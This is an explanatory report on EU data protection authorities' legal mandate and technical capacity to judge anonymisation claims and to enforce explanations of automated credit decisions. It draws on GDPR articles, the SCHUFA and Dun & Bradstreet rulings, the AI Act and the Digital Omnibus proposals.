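# Data protection authorities: their mandate and technical capacity to assess privacy tools and enforce explanations of automated decisions

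## What data protection authorities do and what is being asked of them

A data protection authority is an independent public body that supervises how organisations use personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Every member state of the European Union must have at least one. Some countries have several, such as Germany, which has a federal authority and others for its states. The main law they enforce is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. For *Data Protection Authorities and Information Technology*, Raab and Szekely (2017) sent a survey to 32 national and 46 regional authorities, including Swiss ones, just before the GDPR took effect. Those that answered had between one and 379 employees.

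Data protection authorities supervise controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data and answer for that use. A hospital is the controller of its patient records, and a bank of its customers' accounts. The authorities also supervise processors, firms that only handle data on a controller's behalf, such as payroll services. Public bodies come under the same supervision as companies.

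Raab and Szekely draw on an older list of seven roles that a data protection authority plays: ombudsman, auditor, consultant, educator, policy adviser, negotiator and enforcer. One authority may spend most of its time answering questions from small businesses and commenting on draft laws, while another focuses on investigations. The roles can also conflict, since an authority may later investigate a company that came to it for advice.

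### The life of a case

Most people meet an authority through a complaint. If a shop ignores someone's request to delete their details, for example, the person can write to the authority, which must deal with the matter within a reasonable time. Cases can also start with a report from the controller. The European Commission's guide for businesses, *Enforcement*, explains that if someone steals or leaks a shop's customer database, the shop must tell the authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An authority may also open an investigation on its own initiative because a new technology or a pattern of behaviour worries it.

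Before starting a high-risk use of data, a controller must write an impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people concerned. If the risk remains high after the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the authority before going ahead, and the authority may respond with advice.

During an investigation, the authority can audit the organisation, order it to supply information, and enter premises to reach the equipment that processes the data. Cross-border cases take longer because several authorities have a say. The authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case. *Data Protection Authority & you*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives the example of a clothing retailer with headquarters in Sofia and branches elsewhere. If Sofia decides how all the branches use customer data for marketing, the Bulgarian authority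 leads. The lead authority investigates, shares its findings, and sends the other authorities a draft decision. If they object, it either revises the draft or refers the case for a binding decision to the EDPB, the body in which the EU's authorities agree guidance and settle disputes. According to *Clarity in action* (2026), the EDPB's annual report for 2025, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases that year and reached 572 final decisions under this procedure, and the Board did not have to issue any binding decisions.

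Authorities can respond with measures that range from mild to severe, and the Board's selection of national cases from 2025 shows most of them. An authority can issue a warning when a planned use of data is likely to break the law, or a reprimand when an organisation has already broken it. The Danish authority reprimanded the public broadcaster DR for requiring viewers' names, which it did not need, though it accepted that viewers must create an account to stream programmes. An authority can order an organisation to take specific actions. In a case about Microsoft's education software in schools, the Austrian authority ordered access to the personal data, information about how the software used them, and the deletion of cookies that had no technical purpose. Authorities can also restrict or ban a use of data.

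Authorities can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the more serious breaches. The Croatian authority fined a bank €1.5 million because its mobile app, without a legal basis, scanned the phones of 433,922 customers and sent a list of each phone's installed programs to the bank's central database. The Bulgarian authority fined a municipality much less, €2,556, for keeping copies of identity documents from seven people who had applied for access or parking passes.

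Fines vary so much between countries that averages are not very informative. The EDPB's country table for 2025 lists 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion (the accompanying text gives a slightly lower total, €1.15 billion). Slovakia imposed 542 of them, at an average of under €900. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed four, worth €531 million together. Ireland's authority also received 16,160 new cases from individuals that year and concluded 11,734, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. Few cases therefore end in a large fine after a full inquiry, even in the country that imposes the largest fines.

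An authority's decision may not be final, because controllers can go to court. In Denmark, the courts set the fine. A district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping customer data too long. After the EU's Court of Justice was asked whose turnover should count in setting the fine, a higher court raised it to about €200,700, the amount the authority had originally proposed. The case ran from 2018 to 2025.

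### Mandate and technical capacity

An authority's mandate and technical capacity determine what it can do in such cases. Its mandate is the tasks and legal powers that a law gives it. Its technical capacity is the staff, skills, tools and money it has for examining technology. An authority can have either without the other. The tools can be quite modest, such as the free software the Board offers authorities, which lets an investigator audit a website by visiting it.

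Canada's federal regulator has technical capacity but lacks a full mandate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-25 Annual Report to Parliament on the Privacy Act* (2025) describes a Technology Analysis Directorate that researches how new systems affect personal information and gives guidance on complex technical questions. The Commissioner can summon witnesses and compel evidence but cannot order a company to stop a practice. An investigation ends in recommendations, and if the company refuses them, the Commissioner or the complainant has to ask the Federal Court for an order. "I don't have order-making powers," Commissioner Philippe Dufresne told members of parliament in an exchange on openparliament.ca, adding that the office had to count on companies' collaboration.

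Companies sometimes cooperate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that TikTok changed its privacy practices after a joint investigation with provincial regulators. But the outcome depends on whether the company is willing to change or fears a court case. *Third Time's the Charm*, by the law firm Blakes, counts Bill C-36 as the third attempt at reform since 2020. The bill would move oversight of private companies to a new commission. The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties, according to *Canada's New Privacy Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

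In the EU, authorities tend to have legal powers that they lack the resources to use. Every authority there can legally open an investigation on its own initiative. Yet when the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed staff of all 27 national authorities for *GDPR in practice* (2024), some said their authority could not use this power because the complaints it had to answer took up its resources. These officials were describing their own shortages, and any public body has reason to ask for more money. Their explanation is still plausible, whatever the size of the shortfall, because own-initiative work is easier to postpone than compulsory complaint handling. In 2026, Baden-Württemberg's authority went further, arguing in its statement *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal* ("more tasks, heavier workload, far fewer staff") that the state's planned cuts to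 its budget would breach EU law.

Doubts about the technical capacity of data protection authorities are older than the GDPR. In 1983 the German lawyer Spiros Simitis wrote that authorities had the knowledge to trace an organisation's handling of information step by step. Raab and Szekely quote this and ask whether it was still true three decades later, when there were more authorities and more technologies for them to deal with. The demands have grown since. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that its dealings with organisations over AI products increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. New EU laws on AI and on border databases have added supervisory duties to those in the GDPR. Two jobs in particular test an authority's understanding of technology: assessing privacy tools and enforcing explanations of automated decisions.

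### Judging a privacy tool

Privacy engineering means building systems that collect and reveal less personal data. A privacy tool, often called a "privacy-enhancing technology" in the literature, is a technique that limits what anyone can learn about a person from data. Two of the most common, pseudonymisation and anonymisation, have very different legal effects. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers, such as names, so that only someone with separately kept information can tell who is who. The result is still personal data for whoever holds that information. Anonymisation changes the data so that nobody can identify the people any longer, which takes the data outside the GDPR.

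Suppose a hospital wants to give a research company the records of 40,000 patients, each admitted once in the past year. It deletes names and addresses, replaces each patient number with a random code, and declares the file anonymous. If the file is anonymous, the company can use it without having to comply with the GDPR. If it is not, the hospital will have shared identifiable patients' medical details as if the law did not apply.

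To judge the claim, someone has to check what remains in the file. If each row still shows the date of admission, the year of birth and the patient's sex, there are 58,400 possible combinations of 365 dates, about 80 birth years and two sexes. If the patients were spread evenly across these combinations, about half would be the only person with theirs. Adding the patient's home district, one of 20 equally large ones, would raise the share to about 97%. A colleague who remembers when someone went into hospital, and knows their age and where they live, could pick out the row and read the diagnosis. Real patients are not evenly spread, so the true share would differ and would have to be calculated from the actual file.

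The job therefore takes statistics, a sense of what other information is in circulation and who might want to use it, and enough knowledge of software to check that the file the company received is the one the hospital described. More complex privacy tools, such as those that add random noise to published figures or let several hospitals train one model without pooling their records, can fail in ways that are harder to see by inspecting a table. The job also takes legal skill throughout, because "anonymous" is a legal conclusion that rests on a technical finding.

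### Enforcing an explanation

An automated decision here means one made entirely by automated means that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An access request is a person's demand to see the data an organisation holds about them and, if there has been an automated decision, to learn the logic involved. The authority's second job is to make sure that the organisation's answer gives a real explanation of the decision.

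In Austria, for example, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet refused to disclose the logic, saying it was a trade secret. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which told the company to explain. The company appealed, according to 2B Advice's *ECJ strengthens transparency* (2025), and an Austrian court found that it had broken the law. It was still unclear exactly what the company had to disclose, so the court responsible for enforcing the judgment asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

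According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled in February 2025 that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Merely sending her the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

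That last point makes the job technical, because an authority that receives a scoring model in confidence has to be able to read it and check whether the explanation given to the customer is true of the system. For example, a company might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years longer. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to change. An investigator with access to the system can enter her record again with the two years added and see whether the result changes. An investigator who has only the company's letter can judge whether the explanation is clear, but not whether it is correct. The job also takes some judgement about what an ordinary reader will understand, and the legal skill to weigh a trade secret against a person's right to know.

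The two jobs also come to an authority in different ways. The phone customer knew that she had been turned down and had a reason to complain. A patient in the hospital's file would probably never hear of a problem, so nobody may complain until the harm has happened. Judging privacy tools therefore depends more on work that authorities start on their own initiative, which overstretched authorities say they postpone. Complaints about explanations do arrive, but the complainant usually cannot tell whether the answer she eventually gets is accurate, and nobody will check it unless the authority does.

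Several kinds of evidence help show how well equipped authorities are for this work. Statutes and court rulings establish what an authority may demand and what a controller must do. Staff counts, surveys and interviews indicate who is available to carry out examinations, though much of this information comes from the authorities themselves. Technical tests can establish whether a privacy tool works as claimed and what skills are needed to test it. Case reports show what authorities have examined and what followed, but omit whatever no authority examined. Studies in which outside researchers send their own access requests and compare the answers give some idea of what happens in cases authorities have not yet examined.

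## What the law empowers and obliges authorities to examine

Article 52(4) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires each member state to give its data protection authority the staff, technical and financial resources, premises and infrastructure it needs to work effectively. This standard for technical capacity is vague, with no minimum budget and no requirement to employ engineers. The state must also let the authority choose its own staff and give it a separate, public budget. Article 53 requires the people who head an authority to have the necessary skills, particularly in data protection, but has no equivalent rule for technology.

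Whether a state has met this obligation therefore depends on how much work the law gives the authority. Anyone who argues that a budget is unlawfully small, as Baden-Württemberg's authority did in 2026, has to start from the tasks the law assigns.

### Tasks and powers

Article 57 of the GDPR lists 22 tasks, the last being a catch-all for anything else related to personal data protection. Most involve advice, complaints or paperwork such as approving contract clauses. A few need technical knowledge, because an authority must follow developments in information technology that affect personal data, advise on high-risk projects, and approve the criteria for data protection seals. The article does not rank these tasks, but a complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court, while nobody has a comparable right if it fails to keep up with research on anonymisation.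 This is probably part of the reason complaints take priority when staff are short.

Article 58 gives authorities broad investigative powers. In the hospital example, the authority could demand the original patient records, the file that went to the research company, the table of codes, and the script that produced the file. In the Austrian credit case, it could demand the scoring model. Article 58 does not mention models or source code, but it covers access to "all information necessary" for an authority's tasks, which seems to include them. Article 54 imposes a duty of secrecy on the authority's staff, even after they leave, so a company has little ground for withholding a trade secret from the authority. The right to enter premises varies with each country's procedural law.

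An authority can also order a controller to change its processing "in a specified manner and within a specified period". It could, for instance, tell the hospital to replace each exact admission date with the quarter of the year, leaving 12,800 combinations of quarter, birth year, sex and district. If patients were spread evenly across these, about 4% of the 40,000 would be the only person with their combination, instead of 97%. This is not a complete test, since patients who share a combination may also share a diagnosis. An authority without anyone who can do such a calculation can still order the hospital to comply with the law, but must leave the choice of remedy to the hospital.

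The statute can settle some questions that a survey cannot, such as whether an authority has the legal power to demand a scoring model. EU authorities have that power, so a lack of it cannot explain why one of them has never examined a model. The text cannot show how often investigators use the power or whether they understand what they receive. It is better evidence of what authorities cannot do, because hiring staff does not make up for a missing legal power.

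### What controllers must be able to show

Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, so an investigator can begin by asking for the controller's evidence. Several other articles determine what that evidence should contain.

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, is the main legal basis for privacy engineering. A controller must build effective safeguards into its processing when it plans a system and when it runs it, and the article gives pseudonymisation as an example. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each purpose. The design duty depends on the state of the art, the cost, and the risk to people. Article 25 is hard to enforce without technical staff, because an authority that finds a breach has to explain what a reasonable controller would have built with the techniques available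 at the time, and at what cost.

Article 32, on security, is more concrete. Its appropriate measures include encryption, pseudonymisation and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. An investigator can therefore ask a hospital when it last tested its safeguards and what it found. A hospital that can't answer may have a problem under Article 32 even if its safeguards are good.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment for, among other cases, systematic and extensive automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This should cover most large credit-scoring systems. The document must describe the processing and its purposes, assess the risks and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the planned safeguards. If the risk changes, the controller must check whether its processing still matches the assessment.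 The assessment gives an investigator a useful description of the system, but the controller writes it, and Article 35 does not require it to include test results.

Certification under Article 42 is a way to share the technical work. A controller or processor can apply for a data protection certificate, valid for up to three years, and must give the certifier all the information and access needed for the assessment. Either the authority or an accredited private body issues the certificate, using criteria that the authority or the EDPB has approved. The authority can order a certifier to withdraw a certificate. Certification could in principle bring in expertise that an authority cannot afford to hire, but it is voluntary, and a certificate does not reduce the controller's responsibility or the authority's powers. The authority also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the criteria and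 the certifiers.

### Software makers, launches and borders

Article 25 binds controllers, and the company that makes the software is often not one. Suppose the hospital had anonymised its records with a flawed commercial program whose maker never handles patient data. The maker would be neither a controller nor a processor, so the authority could order the hospital to stop using the program but could not order the maker to repair it. The authority would also have to deal separately with every other hospital that had bought the program.

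The authority has more power over a maker that also hosts the data, since hosting makes the maker a processor. The authority's investigative powers and the security duties in Article 32 then apply to the maker directly, and under Article 28 controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. A draft that the Council, which represents the member states, discussed in April 2026 would extend Article 25 to processors. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the draft, presents this as a way to make compliance easier for controllers. The change would still not cover a company that only sells software.

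The GDPR does not generally require authorities to approve data processing before it starts. A controller must consult the authority beforehand only if its own impact assessment shows that a high risk remains. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this deadline by six weeks and suspend it while waiting for information. It may also use any of its other powers, including banning the processing. National law can require prior authorisation for some projects in the public interest, but most controllers decide for themselves whether they need to consult the authority.

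This is a particular weakness with privacy tools. A controller that believes its tool works will conclude that the remaining risk is low and see no reason to consult the authority. Authorities will therefore tend to hear from controllers that already have doubts, and not from those that wrongly trust their tools.

In cross-border cases, the lead authority's technical capacity also matters to people in other countries. The lead authority is the company's only official contact in the case, and the other authorities involved have four weeks to object to its draft decision, or two weeks if it revises the draft. If none of them objects, the decision binds them all. An objection has to show clearly how significant the draft's risks are, which is difficult for an authority that has not examined the system itself.

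Authorities can work around this by investigating jointly or by asking each other for inspections, and they must normally reply to such requests within a month. A local authority can also handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its country, or substantially affects people only there, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over. Public bodies, such as a welfare office using an algorithm, always stay under their own country's authority. For a company with its main establishment in Dublin, however, the Irish authority would normally lead the technical examination.

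### How much choice authorities have

An authority must handle every complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". The EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty in *Land Hessen* (C-768/21). The case began when an employee of a German savings bank looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank reported this to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hessen but did not tell the customer, because its data protection officer thought he faced no high risk. The employee had confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on.

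The customer found out by chance and complained. He also objected to how much access the bank's employees had to customer records. The commissioner found that the bank's judgement about the risk had not been manifestly wrong, asked the bank to keep its access logs for longer than three months, and took no further action. The customer sued, arguing that the commissioner should have fined the bank.

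In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an authority does not have to impose a fine or use another corrective power every time it finds a breach. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024), explains that an authority may hold back where the controller has already taken the necessary measures on its own initiative. The full text, circulated among member states as the Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), allows inaction only exceptionally, when the controller has put the breach right and its processing now follows the law. The authority must act if a corrective measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It must also examine each complaint with all due diligence, and national courts can fully review its decision.

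A second ruling concerns people who complain often. Article 57(4) lets an authority refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if the authority can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In an Austrian case (C-416/23), the court held in January 2025 that this rule also covers complaints, but that a large number of complaints is not enough to make them excessive. The authority must show that the person intended to abuse the system. The Council's April draft would add a test of abusive intention to Article 57(4).

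These rulings give authorities more discretion over how to close a case than over whether to take it up. This does little to help an authority move staff from individual complaints to its own examinations of privacy tools. Its main discretion there comes from the phrase "to the extent appropriate". Neither ruling settles how deep a technical investigation has to go, for example whether an authority may close a complaint about a poor explanation after reading the company's letter, without examining the model. A complainant could ask a court to decide whether such an investigation was diligent.

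### The AI Act and the question of who should supervise algorithms

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, regulates AI systems according to their risk and partly fills the gap concerning software makers. It places duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those for scoring creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and on the organisations that use them. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. Bodies of this kind already check the safety of products such as toys and machinery, and they can order a company to correct or withdraw a product.

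Member states choose the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act, but for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, they must choose their data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. Financial supervisors normally oversee the AI systems that banks use in their financial services. A bank that scores loan applicants may therefore have to satisfy its financial supervisor under the AI Act and the data protection authority under the GDPR. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, can also request the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

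In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which included changes to how these bodies cooperate. AZOP's *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal* (2026), a notice by the Croatian authority, describes the authorities' response. They accepted a central contact point for requests to companies, but wanted the law to make clear that market surveillance authorities would only pass the requests on and that data protection authorities would keep their independence and powers. They were also concerned about plans to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The postponement went ahead, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an article in the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already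 have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

There is a dispute about who should supervise algorithms. Data protection authorities have a good claim because they already do so in every sector. Nearly all automated decisions about people use personal data, and the GDPR gives the authorities independence, access to systems, and a duty to respond to individuals. They can trace a decision from the input data to the explanation given. However, they have a backlog of complaints, lack power over software makers, and have no special knowledge of lending or medicine.

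Sector regulators have that knowledge. A financial supervisor knows how often different kinds of borrowers default, so it can tell whether a scoring model is any good, which even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model would not reveal. It also deals with the same banks every year and may be able to threaten their licences. But many decisions involve more than one sector. The Austrian customer wanted a phone contract and a credit agency produced the assessment, so it is not obvious whether a telecoms or a financial regulator should have handled the case. A supervisor concerned mainly with the stability of banks may also give less attention to one rejected customer.

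The main argument for a new AI body is that people who can test models are scarce and expensive. Much of the work is the same whether a model ranks job applicants or benefit claims, so one laboratory could serve the whole country. It could also deal directly with the developer instead of examining the same product again for each organisation that uses it. But it would start without case law or experience of complaints, and it would compete with existing regulators for the same few engineers.

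The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is already also their market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a new AI unit, a survey of the systems that the institutions use, and a pilot scheme in which they can test systems under its guidance. It also stresses a strict "functional separation" between the AI Act work and data protection. This precaution is sensible, but it suggests that giving both jobs to one organisation saves less than it might seem, because the same staff cannot simply do both.

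Article 8(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules, so a state cannot simply transfer the decision on whether a file is anonymous to a financial supervisor. It can share the testing, and the most defensible arrangement seems to be a common laboratory that tests privacy tools and explanations for several regulators while each keeps its own legal decisions. The right to request a technical test under the AI Act is already a partial step towards this. There is little practical evidence for or against the arrangement because the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

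### The proposal to change what counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so any change to the definition of personal data affects what an authority may examine. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed such a change in the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the one on AI. According to a Council of the EU paper, information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that lacks the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, though it could still be personal data for someone else. The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a, which would let it set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

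The Commission justified the proposal with a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23). According to a separate article in The National Law Review, the court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of re-identifying people. On this view, the proposal would mostly write existing case law into the GDPR, and Mondaq's *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* calls it arguably a clarification.

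The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises a joint opinion of February 2026 in which the Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data because it went clearly beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what is no longer personal after pseudonymisation, since that would directly affect the scope of the law. However, they supported common templates for impact assessments, and a higher threshold and longer deadline for reporting data breaches, even though authorities would then receive fewer reports.

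The research company that receives the hospital's file does not have the table linking codes to names, so it could argue that the file is not personal data in its hands. Whether that is true would still depend on what the company could find out from admission dates and birth years. But a company that holds no personal data does not have a controller's duty under the GDPR to demonstrate compliance, so an authority might have to establish what each recipient could do with the file before it could demand anything else from that recipient. Authorities have an interest in keeping a wide remit, but their concern on this point seems well founded.

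Member states took their side and deleted both the new definition and Article 41a in their first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The April draft then added Article 29a, which would require the Board to issue an opinion with criteria for judging whether pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone other than the controller from identifying people. The opinion would not bind national authorities or controllers directly, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case. The draft would also stop national authorities from issuing guidelines on matters the Board has already covered. That would reduce duplication, but it would also make it harder for an authority with better technical staff to go further than the others.

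This approach leaves authorities to define a good privacy tool, which adds to their technical work. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the draft for this in June, arguing that it enlarged the Board's mandate without reforming enforcement. The criticism has some merit, because guidance on pseudonymisation does not give national authorities the staff to check whether controllers follow it.

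The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It only partly favours the authorities. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that another article would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), for the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives a more moderate account, in which companies could rely on their legitimate interests, as the GDPR already allows in some cases, and people would keep a right to object. If noyb's reading is right, an authority could still examine how a company trained a model but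 would find it harder to object to the result. The package would also reword the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

Talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin only when the Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl reports that this should happen in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the Digital Omnibus on the GDPR and online privacy alone, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, authorities must apply the existing definition of personal data as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

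## What rulings say an organisation must explain about an automated decision

What an organisation must explain about an automated decision depends on Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 of the GDPR, and on how the EU's Court of Justice interpreted them in two judgments about credit scores, in 2023 and 2025. No article is titled "right to explanation". The closest wording is in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which states that a person should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

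### What the articles require

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require a controller that takes automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else. Controllers usually meet both duties with a general notice written before anyone has applied. Article 15 applies when someone makes an access request, which may come after a refusal. For years lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information" could require more in a reply to a rejected applicant than in a general notice.

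Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to these automated decisions. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

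The duty to explain the logic depends on Article 22. If a bank employee really weighs each loan application, the bank can argue that there was no automated decision and that it owes a rejected applicant only a copy of her data. Cases are harder when one company does the calculation and another makes the decision.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders predictions of whether people will repay. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. Like the savings bank case, it began with a complaint to the Hessen commissioner. The woman had asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights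 secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

She complained in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020 because there was no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. Those rules require the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction, according to a scientifically recognised statistical method. An authority can hardly apply that test without someone who understands statistics.

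The woman went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it seriously affects the person. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The third condition was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" in this way is therefore an automated decision.

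The court's main reason was practical. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the woman could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA. She could demand it from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores, so she would learn nothing even though both companies followed the law.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it. An authority can therefore act against an unlawful scoring system without waiting for a complaint, and a credit agency must qualify for one of the exceptions. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed doubts because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their creation.

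A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, points out that the result relies on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The next case will need its own evidence of that behaviour. Suppose one bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off, and another refuses 600. The first bank fits the court's description. The second seems to take other things into account, but the court set no percentage, so an investigator would need to check the lending records and ask what staff did in the 400 cases they approved.

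### From a refused phone contract to an unfulfilled order

The Austrian phone customer's case shows how long someone can wait for an explanation after winning the right to one. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, after the company challenged the Austrian authority's order to explain its assessment. The company had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how her score was produced, and that the company had at the very least failed to give adequate reasons for withholding more.

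That judgment was final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing further. She asked the City Council of Vienna, which enforces such judgments, to act. The council refused, saying the company had already done enough. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

The judges there had to list what the company must hand over as "meaningful information", and they decided that only an expert could write the list. The expert asked for the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value the customer had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value (ages 25 to 34 might all be treated alike, for example). To check the answer, the expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, calculated by the same rule.

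The information the company gave the customer, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna judges saw clear signs that the company's account was factually wrong, and worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if a company could give a false one.

The Austrian court referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA, then answered in February 2025, more than five years after the final Austrian judgment. Part of the delay came from the original order, which required an explanation without specifying what it should contain. A more precise order might not have stopped the company from appealing, but the city council would have found it harder to treat the earlier answer as sufficient.

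### What the court required

The CJEU first compared the wording of the GDPR's language versions. Where the English text says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for useful, the Romanian relevant and the Polish important, and the court held that all these meanings apply together. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words closer to "procedure" and "principles". The court drew on both and held that a person can require the controller to explain, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result.

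Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty to explain, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient in this kind of case, but it did not say that one would always satisfy the law.

The court dealt separately with the two conflicting results. If the company had withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone operator, the customer could obtain it through her ordinary right to see her data. The company also had to explain why the two results differed.

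Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade or business secret. The court held that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance, because the authority or court that receives the material must weigh the interests case by case. The same procedure applies when an answer would reveal other people's data.

The Vienna judges had also asked whether the authority should check that the company's explanation was accurate. The court's answer mentions only the weighing of interests. But an explanation has to describe what the company actually applied. This requirement and the authority's duty to examine complaints with all due diligence make a strong case that the authority should compare the explanation with the system, at least where a complainant gives reasons to doubt the explanation.

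### Three replies to a rejected applicant

A simple scoring rule makes the requirements easier to see. Suppose a credit agency calculates

Score = 300 + 4 × years at current address + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 60 × missed payments

and the lender refuses anyone below 400. An applicant has lived at her address for five years, earns €2,400 a month and has two missed payments on record. Her score is 300 + 20 + 120 − 120 = 320, so the lender refuses her. She asks the agency why.

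The agency could send her the formula. With only three factors, she could patiently work out the answer if she also knew the pass mark and which values the agency held about her, but the agency would be leaving her to do the explaining. Real scoring systems can have hundreds of factors, and the court had those in mind when it ruled out complex formulas as explanations.

It could instead send a list of the data used: address history, income and payment record. She would then know which of her data were used, as the court requires, but not how they affected the decision. She might assume that her income was the problem. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about "equal weighting" had the same weakness.

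The third reply describes the procedure and adds a counterfactual. The agency might write that it adds points for income and for time at an address and deducts points for each missed payment, that she scored 320 and needed 400, and that with no missed payments she would have scored 440 and passed. This reply comes closest to what the court asked for and is also more useful to her. If the agency adds that one missed payment would give 380, and she believes that one of the two on her record is an error, she can see that correcting it alone would not be enough.

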